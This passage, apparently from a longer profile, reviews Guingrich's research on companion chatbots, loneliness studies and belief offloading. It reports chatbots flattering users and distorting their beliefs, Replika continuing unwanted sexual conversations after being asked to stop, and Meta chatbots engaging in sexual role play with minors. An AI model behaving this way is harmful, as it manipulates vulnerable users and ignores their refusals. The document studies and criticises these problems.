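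The worry makes more sense if it is about who is open to influence. If Guingrich and Graziano are right about the mechanism, a companion chatbot most affects the people who most want company, whether the effect is good or bad. Replika seemed to help those people, but a product that flattered its users or discouraged them from seeing friends might affect them just as easily. Guingrich and Graziano's theory of carry-over effects also allows for habits that make people treat each other worse as well as better.

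This forecast is reasonable, but the trial recorded no harm of this kind. The claim that more people want to connect is also weakly supported. The paper's introduction bases it on evidence that loneliness and isolation have increased, but the trial's results suggest that loneliness and the desire to connect are different things.

### Habit and the limits of the trial

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the Replika users, 14 had continued after day 21 and six were still using it. Of the word-game players, 40 had continued and 26 were still playing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites this as complicating the view that companion chatbots are inherently addictive.

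It is one, for ordinary people paid by researchers to try Replika. But Wordle is a demanding comparison, since millions of people already play it every day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian experiment in which first-year students were more likely to keep chatting with a chatbot than to keep writing a one-sentence journal, and most likely to keep texting another student. Some people may also have a problem even if the average user doesn't. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of their participants as showing signs of dependency, because these participants wanted the AI more and liked it less as the month went on.

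Guingrich and Graziano studied a single product and recruited people whether or not they wanted a companion. Most people who form relationships with companion chatbots choose to, and many talk to them for far longer than ten minutes a day. For security, the researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying. But confiding is a large part of how people become close, and later research suggests that it matters to how users fare.

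### Larger and longer studies

Chatbots can make people feel better for a while. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes experiments in which a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. The Canadian students were also in a better mood after chatting with their chatbot, "Sam", than after journaling.

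Lasting benefits have been harder to find. In an experiment with 296 students, those who talked to the chatbot Sam were no less lonely after two weeks than those who wrote in a journal, while those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student were less lonely than before. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were less likely to express empathy in return. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. However, PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which Replika users were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months, even though the control group had access to counselling.

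Guingrich and Graziano compare their trial with a four-week experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. In the early version of the paper that they discuss, loneliness fell slightly across all the groups, people socialized slightly less, and heavier users did worse. They point out that every group used a chatbot, so the overall changes might have happened anyway. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports that neither using voice instead of text nor discussing personal subjects made a significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, which could mean that heavy use is harmful or that people who are struggling use chatbots more.

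The best evidence of harm comes from a much larger trial in France. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that those who talked to the AI enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

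This does not contradict the Princeton trial, which was far too small to detect a modest effect. The control groups also differed. Fréget and colleagues gave theirs nothing to do, so some of the harm might come from spending time each day on personal problems, rather than from the AI itself. Fréget suggests that AI conversations may prolong rumination. Consistent with this, Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional subjects with the AI for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics with it.

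Another way to measure AI's effects is to take it away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 ChatGPT users' access to AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. So an AI may displace human contact even when people don't use it as a companion. Guingrich and Graziano's trial would almost certainly not have detected an effect of this size.

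The larger studies of people who do treat a chatbot as a companion are mostly correlational. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service with chatbots that play characters, and 237 of them shared their chats. The resulting paper, *The Rise of AI Companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), is separate from the Elon University report with the same main title. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who used them this way had lower well-being. The association was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot.

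Stanford's announcement, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), goes further than this by describing users as lonelier *after* seeking support. A survey at one point in time can't show that, since people who are already unhappy have more reason to confide in a chatbot. Still, the paper covers people who had chosen a companion and what happens when they tell it their troubles, both of which the Princeton trial largely missed. It also makes the trial's finding on vulnerability less reassuring, because having few friends to talk to is a different kind of vulnerability from low self-esteem or neuroticism.

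The same group followed up some Character.AI users about a year later. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and that those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. These indirect associations were tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Like Guingrich and Graziano's mediation analysis, the study cannot show which came first, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time.

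Loneliness and chatbot use may well reinforce each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes research by Folk and Dunn in which people who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. Such a cycle has little chance to develop in a three-week trial that fixes everyone's use at about ten minutes a day.

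## Belief offloading, public work and present role, 2025 and 2026

Guingrich's Replika studies examined how people respond to a chatbot's humanlike manner. Her next paper, *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026), argues that people can rely on an AI system to form, keep or revise their beliefs, and that this can change how they act and what else they believe. The paper offers definitions and hypotheses but reports no experiment, so it does not estimate how often belief offloading happens.

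Dvija Mehta, who contributed equally with Guingrich, works at Eindhoven University of Technology and with the company Arqadia AI. Mehta had previously written about mental action and control in people who use brain-computer interfaces. Umang Bhatt, of the University of Cambridge, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* on machines that learn and think with people.

### How it differs from cognitive offloading

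Cognitive offloading means using one's body or surroundings to make thinking easier. People do it when they tilt their heads to read a sideways page, or save passwords on a computer instead of memorizing them. Relying too much on a tool can weaken the skill it replaces. For example, people who expect to find a fact again with a search engine are less likely to remember it.

Guingrich and colleagues treat offloading a belief as a special and riskier kind of cognitive offloading. Unlike a saved password, a belief commits a person to something, because people act on beliefs, draw conclusions from them and may have to defend them. Someone who offloads a belief can end up with that commitment but without reasons of their own for it. For instance, a student who asks a chatbot to explain Kant's ethics may read a polished account and start endorsing Kant's conclusions without having thought them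 through.

They don't count every request for help as belief offloading. If someone asks an AI for the arguments for and against a policy and then makes up their own mind, that is only delegation. It becomes belief offloading if they support the policy mainly because the AI did.

### Uptake, formation and integration

Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for belief offloading and illustrate them with a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries.

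*Uptake* means that the AI's output helps cause the belief. The chatbot suggests Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket, and the newcomer accepts that this is the place to shop. They might have chosen ALDI, a discount chain, if they had followed their own priorities. This counts as uptake even if the newcomer feels that the choice was entirely their own, because the condition depends only on what caused the belief.

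*Formation* means that the person endorses the belief, reasons from it or acts on it, as when the newcomer goes to Waitrose. Acting on the belief strengthens it, which makes another trip more likely.

*Integration* means that the belief lasts and keeps guiding the person in line with the AI's original suggestion. The newcomer becomes a regular at Waitrose and no longer needs the chatbot's advice.

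A change in one belief may then cascade through related beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues explain this with the BENDING model, in which the psychologist Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a person's beliefs, evidence and perceptions of social norms as a network. A change to one belief affects others according to how strongly they are connected, so changing a central belief can shift many more. In the example, other people start to see the newcomer as "posh", the newcomer comes to agree, and this self-image influences later decisions. Months later, a friend mentions that ALDI is cheaper and that most of their friends shop there.

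Habit could explain most of the example, since people often keep going to the first shop they find without believing much about it. The comparison with cognitive offloading is also less clear than it looks. In that version, the user asks for good prices and quality, the chatbot compares the two shops, and the user picks ALDI. But this user also acts on a belief they got from the chatbot, that ALDI is cheaper. Guingrich and colleagues would call that basic information rather than "belief-laden" content, so their distinction depends on being able to tell the two apart.

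Their other example is more convincing. Someone asks a chatbot to help them word a complaint to their partner, and the chatbot adds that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate or immature. The user starts an argument, now convinced that their partner doesn't respect them. That conviction shapes later decisions about the relationship, and the user begins to believe other bad things about their partner.

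This resembles Guingrich's older concern with how AI affects the way people treat each other, but the mechanism is different. Carry-over effects come from social habits that the user practises on something that seems to have a mind. Here, the user adopts a judgement about a particular person, which could happen even if the chatbot did not seem conscious.

### Whether all three conditions are necessary

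Guingrich and colleagues are inconsistent about how many of the three conditions belief offloading requires. They define it as an interaction that meets all three, and add that persistence distinguishes it from relying on an AI once. But they also write that uptake and formation may be enough, with integration marking the point at which offloading becomes stable. A newcomer who takes the chatbot's advice and visits Waitrose once has not offloaded a belief under the strict definition but may have under the looser one, which may also cover almost everyone who has followed a chatbot's recommendation.

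A footnote suggests that the authors see belief offloading as a matter of degree. That is sensible, but it doesn't fit an "if and only if" definition. Researchers treating it as a matter of degree could question people on the day of a conversation, and would probably find that belief offloading is very common. Under the strict definition, they would have to follow people for weeks or months and would find less of it. They could avoid the problem by reporting how many people reached each stage.

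### Trusting a chatbot and trusting a person

People get many of their beliefs from other people. Guingrich and colleagues argue that getting them from an AI is different because the AI generates or frames a claim in a way the user would not have done alone, rather than only passing on a belief that someone else holds.

Human experts do this too, however. A doctor's diagnosis is a new claim that the patient could not have reached, and the patient usually takes the prescribed pill without reading the research. The paper's general definition of belief offloading includes relying on other people and institutions.

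Their arguments from personalization and scale are better. A chatbot that remembers past conversations is more likely to give answers that match what the user already thinks, and people tend to favour such answers. Millions of people also use the same few models, so a company that changes one of them could shift many users' beliefs in the same direction. A doctor with odd opinions can mislead far fewer people. Users can also pass these beliefs on to friends who never use a chatbot.

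By these arguments, personalization should entrench the differences between users, while shared models should make users more alike. Both could happen, perhaps with political views hardening while tastes in shops converge, but Guingrich and colleagues don't predict which effect would apply to which beliefs. They acknowledge that the size and direction of the effects are open questions.

They also suggest that anthropomorphism, social needs and political ideology may affect how prone people are to belief offloading. They cite the Replika trial as evidence that anthropomorphism predicts a chatbot's social influence. But the trial measured how much people thought Replika had affected their relationships, not whether they had adopted any beliefs from it.

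Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, published an early response to the paper in March 2026, titled *AI is becoming a second brain at the expense of your first*. It summarizes the paper sympathetically and pairs it with *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Some of the study's researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' view of reality, their values or their actions. According to Stack Overflow, severe distortions of reality occurred in about 0.076% of conversations, or 76,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations daily. Users tended to rate the disempowering responses above average, so companies that train chatbots to please users could make the problem worse.

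Stack Overflow treats one of the study's categories, the distortion of value judgements, as essentially the same as belief offloading. The two overlap, since the category includes people who hand all their ethical decisions to the AI. But a chat log rarely shows whether a belief lasted, so the study can't be used to measure how often people reach integration.

### Fellowship, consultancy and podcast

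In much of her public work, Guingrich tries to provide the accessible teaching and discussion that she lacked as a new doctoral student. She was a Social Impact Fellow at All Tech Is Human through GradFUTURES, Princeton's professional development programme for graduate students, and focused on AI companions and chatbots. She told the organisation that she had mentored students from high school to graduate school, as well as startups on the ethics and viability of their AI products, and had never turned down a request. In five years, she said, she hoped to be connecting academia, industry and policy as a researcher, educator and consultant.

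Guingrich founded Ethicom, which PRISM describes as a consulting initiative that provides tools and information for using and developing AI responsibly. She listed it as an affiliation on the belief offloading paper.

Guingrich and Angy Watson launched the podcast Our Lives With Bots on 1 October 2025. Watson is also a psychologist and has worked in industry. In one episode, she tested whether NotebookLM, Google's AI research assistant, could accurately summarize a study about the future of work. The hosts have made series on companion chatbots, children and education, work, and policy, and began one on AI development in May 2026. Their guests have included the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argued that AI will not take everyone's job, and a developer who had left Google's Responsible AI team over ethical worries.

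Our Lives With Bots had reached 26 episodes by 9 June 2026. The two most recent were about chatbots that tell people what they want to hear and the dangers of personalization, and both topics matter to the argument about belief offloading. The tone is much looser than in Guingrich's papers. In their notes for a March episode on superintelligence, the hosts joke that Guingrich expects either "a total wipe-out" or cures for incurable diseases.

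### Benefits and risks of companions

Guingrich gave her fullest public account of companion chatbots in Science Friday's *What Does It Mean To Have A Chatbot Companion?*, broadcast on 6 June 2025. She said the chatbots make many people less lonely in the short term. She thought the long-term effect would depend on whether feeling less lonely led people to spend time with others. If it didn't, the chatbot would replace human contact. Her own trial was too short to test this, but some of the larger experiments since then have found that using AI can reduce time with other people.

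The other guest was David Adam, a science reporter who had written about AI companions for *Nature*. The programme played a message from a listener who used ChatGPT "as my dad", asking it questions such as whether to refinance her house. Adam objected that a father has your best interests at heart, while a chatbot belongs to a company that wants to make money. Guingrich replied that plenty of people have relatives or friends who don't either, and that many turn to chatbots because they lack a healthy alternative. She wanted to know whether the listener, without ChatGPT, would find a person to ask or just scroll through social media.

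That is the right comparison for judging whether a chatbot helps someone, but it doesn't answer Adam's point about control. He had reported that users of an app for romantic AI companions grieved when it closed, even though they knew the companions weren't real. A chatbot can be better than anything else a lonely person has and still leave them dependent on a company that may shut it down.

Guingrich agreed that knowing a chatbot is a machine does not prevent attachment. Some participants in her research felt bad about leaving Replika after it said "I miss you" or kept talking once they had said goodbye.

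### Design, young users and regulation

When the programme's host, Flora Lichtman, tried a companion chatbot, it seemed to flirt with her almost immediately. Guingrich said that it probably was flirting, and that such messages are partly a way of selling subscriptions. But the conversations in her trial had varied widely. Some people never received a romantic message and talked to Replika about the weather or problems at work. She thought the chatbot was more likely to flirt when users gave it little to respond to, such as a string of one-word answers.

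This may explain some of the flirting, but not the worst complaints. Lichtman cited Drexel University researchers who had found hundreds of reviews in which users said Replika continued unwanted sexual conversations after they asked it to stop. Guingrich said the developers would probably call this a bug, but that it would be a problem if they had designed the behavior to sell the premium version. She called for regulation, clear boundaries and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses so that developers can fix the cause.

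According to PRISM, Guingrich has also proposed a design framework for companion chatbots, but PRISM's summary gives no details. Her published suggestions, such as having chatbots decline to respond to abuse, are more piecemeal.

On Science Friday, Lichtman raised a report that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with users who said they were minors. Guingrich replied, speaking of regulation in general, that advocacy groups were pressing Congress to act but that "policy just cannot keep up". Her podcast, Our Lives With Bots, devoted four episodes to children and teenagers, whom the hosts call one of the most vulnerable groups of AI users. The episodes covered lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, AI toys and the use of AI in schools. One guest, the psychologist Pilyoung Kim, had found that parents were more likely to recommend a humanlike chatbot as social support for their teenagers,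 so leaving the choice to parents may not protect teenagers.

Some governments have since moved faster than Guingrich expected. In *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that China has introduced sweeping rules to limit "emotional dependence" on chatbots, and links the rules to the country's low birth rate. In April 2026, before the rules took effect, Our Lives With Bots discussed them along with new laws and bills in New York.

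The hosts had reservations about the Chinese rules, which they called "heavy-handed." The rules also restrict what chatbots can say about socialism and history. Controlling those answers gives a government the kind of power over people's beliefs that Guingrich and colleagues worry about AI companies having. The hosts also pointed out that checking users' ages or watching for signs of distress means collecting sensitive data about them.

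### Humanoid robots and a new subfield

Guingrich expects humanoid robots to lead more people to see AI as conscious. This is plausible, since a robot that talked as well as current chatbots would combine a humanlike body with humanlike conversation.

She has also called for a subfield of psychology devoted to human-AI interaction. According to PRISM, she argues that psychological mechanisms such as anthropomorphism will still matter as AI advances. This is a good answer to the complaint that studies of chatbots are out of date by the time they are published. Replika has changed since her first survey. She told Science Friday that it used an adapted version of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023 and now runs on its own model. Still, a mechanism found with one product may work differently in another, so researchers in the new field would have to keep repeating their studies on new systems.

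### Present role

Guingrich had probably completed her doctorate by May 2026. Princeton's notice for her October 2025 talk on the trial she ran with Graziano listed her as a PhD candidate, and PRISM's page still did so in April 2026. But on 10 May, Our Lives With Bots opened an episode with the announcement "There are now TWO doctors in the house!", apparently meaning that both hosts now had doctorates.

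The Graziano Lab page still listed Guingrich as a graduate student on 4 June 2026, but its information about Metzgar was already out of date. As of December 2026, the title of Guingrich's dissertation, the date of her defence and any new academic post remain unconfirmed. Her most recent confirmed roles are founder of Ethicom and co-host of the podcast.
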